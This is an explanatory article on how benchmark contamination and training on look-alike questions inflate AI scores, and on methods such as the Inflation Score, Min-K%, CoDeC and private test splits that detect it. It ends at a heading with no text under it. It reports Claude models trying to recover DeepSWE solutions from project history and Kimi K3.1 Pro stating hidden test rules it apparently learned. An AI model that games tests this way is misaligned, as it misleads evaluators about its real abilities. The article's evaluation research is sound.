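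Several model families, most clearly Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The largest drop was 13% in the first version of the paper, from May 2024, but 8% in the revised version. Scores barely fell for the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even the models with large drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

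Some of the gap probably came from leakage. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the models with the largest gaps, a version of Mistral 7B with extra mathematical training, showed little sign of having memorised the text. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that rewarded good solution steps. Zhang's team suspected that this process had passed on information about GSM8K's solutions even if the problems never entered the training data.

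GSM1k is better at detecting memorised questions than at detecting benchmaxxing. People could hardly tell its problems from GSM8K's, so a model trained on thousands of GSM8K look-alikes would be just as well prepared for GSM1k as for GSM8K. It could score equally high on both and still struggle with the same arithmetic in a different setting.

### How to make a look-alike question

A developer can easily produce look-alike questions by giving a model one question and asking for another. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026), a paper on synthetic training data, includes a prompt for doing this with multiple-choice exams. The new question must be related to the original but not a paraphrase, and must match its field, subfield, number of options and approximate difficulty. The model must first solve the new question and check that only one option is defensible. It must also write a new answer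 and explanation instead of reusing the old ones.

A filter that looks for runs of identical words would miss the result. The prompt is a normal research tool, and whether its use amounts to benchmaxxing depends on the starting questions. Starting from a varied collection of textbook exercises gives the model broad practice, but starting from a benchmark's test questions may give it a close variant of every question on the test.

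### The Inflation Score

In controlled experiments, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues trained models of several sizes, some on synthetic data that resembled a benchmark and some on the test set itself, and compared the effects. They reported the work in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference.

Their measure, the Inflation Score, requires a held-out test of the same capability as the benchmark. It is the amount by which the extra data widens the gap between a model's accuracy on the two tests, compared with a baseline model that did not get the extra data. As a formula, this is

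I = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀),

where B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out test. The subscript 1 stands for the model with the extra data and 0 for the baseline.

Suppose the baseline model scores 50% on the benchmark and 46% on the held-out test. Three kinds of extra training each raise its benchmark score to 70%, but they have different effects on the held-out score. (The figures are invented.)

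| Training | Benchmark | Held-out test | Gap in points | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 46% | 4 | – |
| Varied exercises | 70% | 66% | 4 | 0 |
| Look-alike questions | 70% | 53% | 17 | 13 |
| Copies of the test | 70% | 46% | 24 | 20 |

The score also equals the gain on the benchmark minus the gain on the held-out test. The look-alike questions raised the benchmark score by 20 points and the held-out score by 7, so the score is 13 even though 7 points of the gain carried over. A model can therefore have a positive score and still have learned something.

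Four points of the 17-point gap existed before the model trained on look-alike questions, perhaps because the held-out test is slightly harder. Subtracting this baseline gap keeps an evaluator from attributing all 17 points to the look-alike questions.

The subtraction works only if the difference in difficulty affects both models equally. If most of the held-out problems are far too hard for the model, even a real improvement will hardly raise its held-out score, and the subtraction will count that improvement as inflation. The held-out test therefore has to require nearly the same skill as the benchmark.

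Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data close to a benchmark can inflate the score as much as training directly on the test set, so removing the test items from the training data may not make a score any less misleading. Their result doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

The finding also points to a limit of equal fine-tuning. If every model is trained on the same look-alike questions, the comparison between them may be fair even though all their scores overstate what they can do on other tasks.

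### Factory-GSM

The Inflation Score measures how much of a gain fails to carry over but doesn't identify the cause. To find out whether the models had learned to reason or picked up shortcuts, Thankaraj and colleagues rewrote GSM8K as a new test, Factory-GSM. Each problem keeps the original solution's structure but changes the surface context.

One GSM8K problem is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. A look-alike question might describe a workshop that makes 16 bolts a day, rejects three, keeps four for repairs and sells the rest for $2 each. A pupil who understood the duck problem could solve this one too, but a pupil who had only learned what to do with problems about eggs might get it wrong.

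The benchmaxxed models did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. Thankaraj and colleagues think this is because the models had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark instead of robust reasoning. The rewritten problems keep the same steps, so the mathematics is no harder. This makes them a more convincing test than a new set of unrelated problems. The unfamiliar setting could still make the text harder to follow, so the conclusion also depends on scores dropping much less for models without the look-alike training.

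Factory-GSM can reveal a weakness that GSM1k would miss. GSM1k keeps the style of the original problems, so practising that style helps on both the original test and GSM1k. Factory-GSM changes the setting, so skill tied to the old setting helps little.

### Gradient similarity and the audit of 46 models

Developers who want to remove look-alike questions from their data often compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two questions with similar embeddings are probably about similar things. This method may find another problem about eggs but miss the one about bolts, even though practice on the bolt problem could help a model just as much.

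Thankaraj and colleagues tried comparing gradients instead. A gradient describes how a model's error on a question changes with each of its weights, and training uses it to adjust them. If g is the gradient for a practice question and h the gradient for a test question, one common measure of their similarity is

(g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖),

which runs from −1 to 1. After one small training step on the practice question, the model's loss on the test question falls by roughly γ(g · h), where γ is the learning rate. A high similarity therefore means that practising one question directly helps with the other, whatever the two are about.

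Gradient similarity detected the specialised training better than embeddings did, though imperfectly. High similarity alone does not prove benchmaxxing, since any good mathematics training should also help with a mathematics test. Thankaraj and colleagues argue that evaluators should look for training signals concentrated close to the benchmark. Doing this with gradients requires the model's weights and its training data, and few developers release the data.

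The researchers also audited 46 models with published weights and found patterns similar to those in their experiments. This suggests that the problem also occurs in models that researchers haven't benchmaxxed on purpose. However, the audit is weaker evidence about the cause, because released models rarely have a baseline that differs only in the extra data, as the models in the experiments did. Leakage, differences in difficulty or the developer's other training choices could also contribute to a gap in a released model's scores.

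### Gains from text that does not resemble the test

A rise in a benchmark score after training on synthetic data doesn't always come from look-alike questions. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on text from a Qwen model raised GSM8K scores. To test whether samples that resembled the benchmark were responsible, the researchers measured each sample's similarity in meaning to its nearest GSM8K problem. They split the samples at a cosine similarity of 0.35 and trained separate models on the two parts, and scores rose by almost the same amount in both cases.

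The source of the text mattered more. A small Qwen2.5 model improved most when it trained on text it had generated itself, and it gained less from Qwen3-8B's text than from Qwen2.5-7B's, although Qwen3-8B is larger and more capable. If the training had worked by teaching new mathematics, the more capable teacher would probably have helped more. The pattern fits training that brings out something the student already has, which could be real skill, a familiar answer format or a memory of test questions.

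These results are consistent with those of Thankaraj and colleagues, who showed that look-alike data can inflate a score but didn't show that every gain comes from it. The split at 0.35 also relied on similarity in meaning, the kind of measure that did worse than gradients at detecting specialised training, so some samples that looked unrelated to GSM8K may have exercised the same solution steps. Because the gains were on GSM8K itself, they don't show whether the models improved at other mathematics.

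### DeepSWE

The same question arises for coding agents, which are tested on much longer tasks. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the training-data company Datacurve, has 113 tasks from 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. Most coding benchmarks reuse bugs that maintainers have already fixed, but Datacurve pays engineers to invent new tasks, according to Shi (2026) in *DeepSWE*. Many of these engineers maintain the projects or are among their main contributors. Because the tasks were new, there should have been no published solutions for a model to memorise or look up when Datacurve released the benchmark.

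The instructions are short, at 2,158 characters on average, but the reference solutions average 668 lines of code. The tests check what the finished program does and leave the agent free to organise the code. This is meant to avoid the overly narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, agents work without internet access, and each leaderboard entry covers four attempts at the whole set.

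Datacurve has also had to close off the project history. In the runs Shi's team examined, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a solution from the history 25% of the time, and Opus 4.7 18% of the time. The team saw no such attempts by GPT models. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE removes everything from the history except the starting point.

Datacurve provides DeepSWE's tasks and reference solutions so that others can run the test, but developers can now train on them or on imitations of them. Shi acknowledges that the tasks underrepresent finding bugs and reorganising existing code, which take up much of an engineer's time. A model tuned to DeepSWE could therefore improve at building features without improving at other parts of the job.

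### MaxxBench

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench in October 2026 to test how well agents perform when familiar tasks change. They altered the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, small changes like this sharply reduced many agents' scores.

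That preprint repeated the comparison with two models, using the same harness for the original and altered tasks. Each model made four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points | Altered score as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 81% |

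The drops are unlikely to be due to chance. A very cautious calculation treats each score as only 89 independent results and ignores how closely the two sets of tasks are related. By that calculation, Kimi's drop exceeds the 12.4 points needed for statistical significance, and DeepSeek's falls just short of the required 13.4. The true thresholds should be lower because the models attempted the tasks repeatedly and the two sets are paired.

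The models kept about four-fifths of their success rate, so they had clearly not just memorised the old solutions. Kimi also stayed ahead of DeepSeek, although its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. Two models are too few to say much about how the changes affect rankings.

The researchers conclude that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. The drops are consistent with that conclusion, but they would also occur if the altered tasks were harder.

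### Whether the altered tasks are simply harder

An agent given an extra requirement may forget it. If every change in MaxxBench added one requirement to an otherwise identical task, and Kimi K3.1 Pro missed it in 19% of the attempts that would have succeeded without it, the model's score would fall from 83.8% to about 68%. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, missing the requirement in 18% of such attempts would explain the whole drop.

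Such rates are quite possible without any overfitting. Shi reports that Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in roughly two-thirds of the runs his team examined. For example, an agent asked to support two ways of calling a function might build only one. The figure may not apply to Kimi or DeepSeek, but it shows that even a strong agent can often overlook a requirement.

The rerun used the same harness throughout, which rules out a change of harness as the cause. The tests were also updated, so an agent shouldn't fail for correctly completing an altered task. But the altered tasks could still be harder than the originals.

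GSM1k's creators addressed this issue by testing the problems on people. That is useful but not conclusive, because people and models can find different things hard, as may have happened with the rebuilt ImageNet. The leading models' scores also barely fell, which suggests the new problems were not much harder, although harder problems tend to lower scores less for models already close to the maximum.

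A baseline like the one in the Inflation Score would be the most direct control for MaxxBench. An evaluator could run both sets of tasks on a model whose training ended before Datacurve published DeepSWE. If that model lost 5 points on the altered tasks and a newer one lost 16, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the other 11. If both lost about 16, there would be little sign of overfitting. The two models should be similar in ability, because a weak model and a strong one can lose different numbers of points on harder tasks.

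Another solution is to write two versions of every task before releasing either, and choose at random which one to publish. Neither set would then be systematically harder. If a model did better on the published set by more than chance would explain, the advantage would have to come from exposure to that set or from training on imitations of it. This method also wouldn't need an old model, which may be too weak for the tasks.

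The kind of mistake an agent makes can also help separate the explanations. An agent that finds a task hard might write code that crashes or leave out a feature, while one that has overfitted to the original may produce a good solution to the old task. In a separate test, Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule from the original benchmark after they edited the task to contradict it. This behaviour is hard to explain by difficulty alone, but it is better evidence of leaked test content than of practice on look-alike questions.

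## How evaluators look for traces of test questions in a model

Kimi K3.1 kept applying a rule that its instructions contradicted, which was unusually clear evidence of exposure to the benchmark. Evaluators usually have weaker evidence, and what they can look for depends on their access to the model. A developer can search the training data. An outsider who has the model's weights can calculate the probability it assigns to each token of a text. With most commercial models, outsiders see only what the model writes.

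### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training text for the test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, and developers have used variations of the method ever since. The evaluator chooses a length, say 13 words, and a program searches the training data for every run of that many consecutive words in each test question, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. If any run appears, the question counts as leaked. The developer can then delete the matching text before training, or compare the model's scores on matched and unmatched questions afterwards.

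This search works only if the leaked copy keeps the original wording. One GSM8K problem begins, "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber." A copy that begins, "For a robe you need 2 bolts of blue fiber plus half as much in white," requires the same arithmetic, but the longest run the two sentences share is five words. A French translation would share no run of words. A model could still learn the answer from the paraphrase or the translation.

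Searching for shorter runs of words would catch more paraphrases, but it would also turn up text unrelated to the test. For example, Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, counted the seven-word phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction", a standard ending for mathematics problems, 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developer has published all of its data.

Exact matching can still find many test questions. Anand searched the OLMo 2 data for a run of 15 words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem and found it for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough (53%). A run of 25 words, which is very unlikely to match by chance, appeared for 77 of 219 problems (35%). Only 8% of the 15-word runs and 7% of the 25-word runs appeared in a large collection of ordinary web text, so most of the copies were probably in data that the developer had selected for its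 mathematics, and filtering only the web crawl would have missed them.

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely run such a search. The same obstacle limits gradient similarity.

### Min-K%

An evaluator who can see a model's token probabilities can look for traces of test questions without the training data. Training on a passage raises the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, so if those probabilities are unusually high, the model may have been trained on the passage. The simplest check averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens, but most tokens in any text are easy to predict and provide little evidence.

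Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only the hardest tokens. The evaluator runs the passage through the model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and keeps the K% with the lowest probabilities. If there are m of these, the score is

(1/m) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the token at position i and the sum covers only the m tokens kept. A score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the passage.

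For a passage of ten tokens with K set at 20, the score is the average of the natural logarithms of the two lowest token probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, their logarithms are −4.6 and −3.2, and the score is −3.9. If the model has trained on the passage, the two lowest probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.5, which gives a score of −0.9.

The method relies on unseen passages containing a few tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Formulaic text may contain none, so a new school mathematics problem written in stock phrases can score higher than an oddly worded passage from the training data. One remedy is the zlib ratio, which compares the model's probabilities with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Formulaic text compresses well, so the ratio partly corrects for its predictability.

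### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Yonatan Oren et al., 2024) avoids the problem of formulaic text by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the same benchmark questions in different orders. A benchmark's questions usually come in one file, in an order that is often arbitrary. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and will then assign a higher probability to the published order than to most others. A model that has never seen the file is no more likely to favor an arbitrary published order than any other.

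The evaluator joins the questions in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. She then does the same for m random orders. If b of them score at least as high as the published order, the p-value is

(1 + b) / (1 + m).

Suppose an evaluator tries 99 random orders and two do at least as well as the published one. The p-value is 3/100, or 0.03, so a model that had never seen the file would produce a result this strong 3% of the time. With 99 random orders, the p-value can't go below 0.01 however well the model has memorized the file, so stronger evidence requires more random orders.

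The test has a known false alarm rate, which is rare among these methods, but the rate applies to one benchmark at a time. An evaluator who checks 20 clean benchmarks at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The calculation is also valid only if the published order is arbitrary. If the benchmark's makers sorted the questions by topic, each question would help to predict the next, and even a model that had never seen the file would tend to favour the published order. The test misses any leak that doesn't preserve the order, for example if a developer shuffled the questions before training or if the questions appeared in the training data one at a time, on different web pages.

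### Dataset inference

Some methods combine weak evidence from many questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes and tests three of them, including LLM Dataset Inference. This method needs the suspect benchmark and a comparison set of similar texts that the model has certainly never seen. The evaluator calculates several scores for every text, such as the average probability and Min-K%, and uses part of each set to work out how best to combine them. The evaluator then uses the remaining texts to test whether the benchmark looks more familiar to the model than the comparison set does.

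The benchmark questions and the comparison texts must differ only in whether the model has seen them. If the questions are shorter or plainer, the model may do better on them for that reason alone, and the test will wrongly indicate a leak.

A matching set of unseen questions is hard to find, so a variant called Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates one. The evaluator trains a small model to write new endings for passages from the benchmark and uses those endings as the unseen texts. Artificial endings differ from real ones in style, so she trains one classifier to distinguish them by wording alone and another that also uses the audited model's probabilities. If the second classifier is clearly better, she concludes that the audited model was trained on the real endings.

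### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a method that needs no comparison set. It is called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, and it has three steps:

1. Measure the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a question.
2. Put another question from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again.
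3. Repeat this for every question. The score is the percentage of questions for which the added question lowered the model's confidence.

If an extra question lowers the model's confidence on 870 questions out of 1,000, the score is 87%. Zarzecki and colleagues follow the method's creators in treating a score above 80% as a sign of strong contamination, one below 60% as no sign of it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

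An example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material, because it shows the format, vocabulary and style of what follows. A model that has trained on the benchmark already has that information. The example may even make it perform worse, because text that resembles one memorised question can disrupt its recall of another.

In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC almost perfectly separated datasets the models had trained on from newer ones. One hundred questions were enough for a stable score. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a chosen dataset, the dataset's CoDeC score rose above 90% every time.

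But CoDeC measures how familiar a model is with a kind of text, not just whether it has seen particular questions. After the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, its score was also high for MMLU questions it had never seen. Training on altered versions of the questions had a similar effect. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data.

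This makes CoDeC better than word matching at catching paraphrases, and it can detect some benchmaxxing as well as leakage. But it may not distinguish a developer who trained on the test from one who used only the practice questions that many benchmarks publish for training.

### Completing a half-shown question

An evaluator who can see only a model's outputs can give it the first part of a test question and check whether it writes the rest. Wu and colleagues used this method to show that Qwen2.5 had probably trained on MATH-500. The method assumes that a model can write the rest only if it has seen the question, and Anand set out to measure how often this assumption is wrong.

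He tested seven models on MATH-500 and on 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems appeared after all seven models, so none of the models can have memorised them, but three might have seen the 2025 problems. He cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words and scored the model's continuation in two ways. One required an exact match. The other used ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, and flagged a problem if the score reached 0.75.

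Short endings caused many of the flags. After the 60% cut, ROUGE-L flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words left, but 5.5% of those with at least 25. The beginning of a problem often determines its ending, for example when the last few words repeat a quantity that the problem has already defined.

After the 80% cut, even exact matching flagged 8.6% of the results on the AIME problems. On the 2026 problems alone, it flagged 6.2%, all of them false alarms. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all the model has left to write. After the 40% and 60% cuts, exact matching produced no false alarms. Wu and colleagues' main result used exact matching after a 60% cut, so this check does not cast doubt on it.

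Anand also removed most of the false alarms by counting a flag only when models from other families mostly failed on the same problem. If a problem's ending is easy to guess, models from other developers should guess it too. After the 60% cut, this left 11.4% of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and at most 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5 family.

Models can sometimes reproduce even long passages that they never trained on, as shown in a 2025 paper by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues that Anand cites. This could happen, for example, if the training data contains near-copies that differ by a few words and the model fills in the rest. That would still be contamination in the broad sense, but a developer who had deleted every exact copy could truthfully say that the passage was not in the data.

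Reproduced test material is much stronger evidence of contamination when the prompt gives the model little help. OpenAI's questions about SWE-bench Verified could have given away part of the answer, whereas the continuation probe's prompts contained no part of the items ERNIE reproduced.

### A black-box version of CoDeC

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) adapts CoDeC's idea to models whose token probabilities evaluators can't see. Evaluators give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether the next token it writes is correct. They then repeat the test with excerpts from three similar passages added before this one. Of the predictions that switch between correct and wrong, the score is the share that become wrong.

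They illustrate this with two patent texts and a small Pythia model. On a text from the model's training data, the added passages spoiled 11 predictions and corrected 2, which would give a score of 85%. On a patent from 2025, which the model can't have seen, they spoiled 1 and corrected 10, for a score of 9%.

Adding the text changes only about a tenth of predictions, so testing every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 tokens per passage from words that also appear in the added text. An audit of 100 passages takes 3,200 queries, since each token needs one prediction with the added text and one without.

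The table compares the methods by AUC, the probability that a dataset the model trained on scores higher than one it didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Method | Access needed | AUC in Zawalski and colleagues | AUC in Lau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Token probabilities | 75.7% | 58.5% |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Zlib ratio | Token probabilities | 89.6% | 75.9% |
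| CoDeC | Token probabilities | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| Verbatim completion | Outputs | – | 73.2% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | Outputs | – | 95.2% |

The output-only method did nearly as well as CoDeC. It still worked on most of the models after post-training, although its AUC for OLMo 7B fell from 91.0% to 85.9%.

Both studies probably overstate how well these methods would work on a disputed benchmark. Their unseen text was published after the models' training data, so it can differ from that data in topic and style, and a detector may pick up that difference instead of memorization. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also audited commercial models, but describe those results as mainly exploratory and point out where they are unreliable.

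### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Schaeffer and Räuker looked for specific content from Terminal-Bench in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The benchmark uses hidden tests to check an agent's command-line work, and some of those tests enforce rules that the task's instructions don't mention. An agent that states such a rule has either guessed it, found it in its working environment or learned it in training.

The report was published on 3 November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. According to the summary in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules as though they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

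The comparison is informative because the two models are closely related. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released in July. If only the newer model states the rules, it most likely learned them during that extra training. It could have learned them from the text of the hidden tests, or from reinforcement learning on the tasks, where attempts that happened to follow a hidden rule would have been rewarded. There is no direct evidence for either.

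*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and K3 did so on 1 of 63. If both models were equally prone to this, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

In a second test, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro's list included an apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for K3. The figures from normal solving are better evidence, because this set-up makes a model more likely to make up plausible instructions, which may be why K3's rate also rose.

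An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule in both tests, and the researchers call the cases it found candidates. The judge had to recognise a rule even in different wording and check that it hadn't appeared in the instructions or the earlier output of the agent's tools. If it mistook reasonable guesses for recalled rules, the counts would be too high. The same judge found only one case in K3's normal attempts, which provides a rough check on this. But a more capable model may also guess more of what a test is likely to require.

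Guessing could explain some cases more easily than others. One task requires a harmony for four voices in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, it gave a range of notes for each voice, and all four ranges matched the hidden test. Music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so the model could have supplied them from general knowledge.

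The result on another task, foodstuff-beta-activity, is harder to explain as guesswork. K3.1 Pro considered an extra step in its calculation but rejected it because, according to its reasoning, the instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such rule, yet the model left out the step despite its concern about the physics, and its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. Guesswork is also a poor explanation for the result on the edited task in Schaeffer and Räuker's own study.

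The rerun supports the main finding but doesn't confirm the figure of 23.3%. The evidence that K3.1 Pro had some exposure to Terminal-Bench's tests is fairly strong. Neither experiment measured how many points that exposure added to its score.

### How often the detectors are right

Researchers who create detection methods usually test them under favourable conditions, on models with simple training and public data. In a 2025 survey, Yujuan Fu and colleagues found that many methods depend on assumptions that researchers rarely check. In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues tested three of the methods under harder conditions.

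One experiment used The Pile, a public collection of text with a training part and a test part. The Pythia models trained only on the training part. The researchers took 2,000 documents from each part of four sections of the collection, to match the size of a typical benchmark, and applied each detection method to four sizes of Pythia. That gave 16 cases in which the model had trained on the text and 16 in which it had not.

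| Method | Seen text correctly identified | Unseen text correctly identified | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 12 of 32 |

CoDeC reported contamination every time. This is consistent with its near-perfect results elsewhere, because the two parts of The Pile come from the same sources and look alike, so a model trained on one is familiar with the other. An evaluator faces the same difficulty when checking whether a model has seen a benchmark's test questions or only its practice questions.

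Post-Hoc Dataset Inference never detected text the model had seen. Zarzecki and colleagues think 2,000 documents were too few to train a model that could write realistic endings. LLM Dataset Inference did well, but only because the test part of The Pile was an ideal set of unseen texts for comparison. Such a set may not exist for a benchmark whose questions have all been public for years.

The study covered 25 models, including instruction-tuned models and specialised medical and Polish-language ones. Across all of them, the methods were correct in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%). None of the methods could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on.

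Detection is even harder in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that reinforcement learning can hide an earlier leak. It also found that detectors did little better than chance after researchers fine-tuned reasoning models on test questions with worked reasoning. Lau and colleagues' results for post-trained models are more encouraging, but they don't settle whether detection works on reasoning models, because they concern text from the first large training run, and the later training in their study did not use this kind of reinforcement learning.

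### Why a negative result clears nobody

Each detection method checks for a particular trace, which a model can lose while still benefiting from the leak. Word matching misses questions that have been paraphrased, and the ordering test fails if they have been shuffled. Further training may also leave a model unable to recite a question that it can still answer from memory. This may have happened with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The original model completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly in Wu and colleagues' test, but the distilled model completed only 2.6% in Anand's test. The distilled model may still have gained from the questions the original had memorised, though Anand says that this isn't proof.

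Anand found another mismatch in Olmo 3, whose developers had removed benchmark questions from the later stages of training but not from the first. ROUGE-L flagged the model on 1 of the 28 MATH-500 problems that had a matching run of words in ordinary web text, and on 16 of the 163 problems with no match in either collection he searched. Anand could not search Olmo 3's own data, so he searched its predecessor's instead. Even so, if the test had been detecting memory, it should have flagged a larger share of the problems with matches than of those without.

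A negative result can be weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on a benchmark. In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 have trained on a certain benchmark. A completion test flags 30 of those and wrongly flags 2 of the others. Of the 32 flagged models, 30 (94%) have trained on the benchmark. But so have 70 of the 168 models that pass, so passing the test lowers the probability of contamination only from 50% to 42%.

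A developer therefore provides little reassurance by announcing that its model passed such a test. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend relying mainly on open records of the training data, with statistical tests as supporting evidence. Outsiders could then search the records for test questions, although a simple search would still miss paraphrased ones.

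## What private and renewed test sets can show

Methods that look for traces of leaked questions often lack clean questions for comparison. A benchmark's makers can provide them by publishing one part of the test and keeping another part secret. A model's public-private gap is its score on the public part minus its score on the private part. If the makers split the questions at random, as Kaggle does, neither part should be systematically harder. This avoids the main doubt about GSM1k and MaxxBench, which is whether the questions being compared are equally difficult.

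### The two halves of MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to agents. The benchmark, which Scale AI runs, tests whether an agent can find and use the right software tools, such as a search engine, a map or a company's database. An agent passes a task if its answer covers at least 75% of a checklist of facts. Experts wrote 1,000 tasks, and the team published 500 chosen at random and kept the other 500 private.

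In May 2026 the team reported results for 20 models, with gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 points. Kimi K2.5 was the only model that did better on the private half. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the open models. The gap was unrelated to a model's overall pass rate. Bandi and colleagues treat a large gap as a reason to investigate and warn that it isn't direct evidence of memorisation.

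Chance alone can produce a sizeable gap. For a model that passes a fraction p of the tasks, the standard error of the difference between two random halves of 500 is

√( 2p(1 − p) / 500 ).

At a pass rate of 65%, about the average for these models, that is 3.0 points. If the gap were due only to chance, it would be within 5.9 points in either direction 95% of the time. Bandi and colleagues highlight gaps above 6 points, a threshold close to this limit.

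Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results as a whole. The published averages give a mean gap of about 5.9 points across the 19 models they cover. The models' gaps aren't independent, because if one half of the tasks is slightly easier, that helps every model. But even if all the models had passed and failed exactly the same tasks, a mean gap of 5.9 points would be at the edge of the 95% range. The models surely differed in which tasks they passed, which would put the mean outside that range.

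Exposure to the public tasks doesn't explain most of OpenAI's gap either. All six OpenAI models had gaps between 7.0 and 9.6 points, including o3 Pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025, months before the benchmark came out. Using o3 Pro as the baseline, as in the Inflation Score, leaves at most 2.6 points for any newer OpenAI model, which is well within chance. The baseline is imperfect because o3 Pro passed only 44.5% of the tasks. Still, the gap may exist because the public half is easier for these models, or because the software that connects them to the tools affects the two halves differently.

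Small amounts of inflation take a lot of work to detect. A benchmark with the same pass rate would need about 4,400 tasks in each half to distinguish a gap of 2 points from chance. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours on each MCP-Atlas task, so a benchmark of that size would take them about 40,000 hours.

### A reserve set

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) present *NitiBench+*, a benchmark of 1,670 questions on Thai law taken from court decisions. A panel of AI models marks each answer out of 10. The researchers published 498 of the questions, rank models on a private set of 500, and keep the other 672 in reserve to replace the private set if it leaks.

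Akarajaradwong and colleagues also measured the gap between public and private scores for 13 open-weight models they had no reason to suspect of having seen the public set. The scores differed by 0.05 points on average and never by more than 0.16. If a future model scores a whole point higher on the public questions, the difference will be hard to attribute to chance or easier questions, and the team would conclude that the model had seen the public set.

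A small gap is weaker evidence that a model's score is sound. Practice on similar questions would raise scores on both sets, as it would on GSM8K and GSM1k. Training on the court decisions could also inflate both scores, because the model may know some of the verdicts even though the private questions are unpublished.

The gap also can't show whether the private set has leaked, because a leak would raise the private score and make the gap smaller. The team could check for a leak by comparing scores on the private set with scores on part of the reserve, though that would use up that part.

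### Marker strings

Every file that Akarajaradwong and colleagues release contains a canary string, a long, random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it, without comparing the data with every test question.

Outsiders can also use the string to check a model. If the model completes it from the first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text that included the string, because a long random sequence is nearly impossible to guess. That text could be a web page about the string rather than the benchmark, so the check doesn't prove that the model saw the questions.

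The filter works only if developers choose to run it, and it misses copies without the string. Someone who pastes a single question into a forum post or a research paper usually won't include the string.

### Planting test questions on purpose

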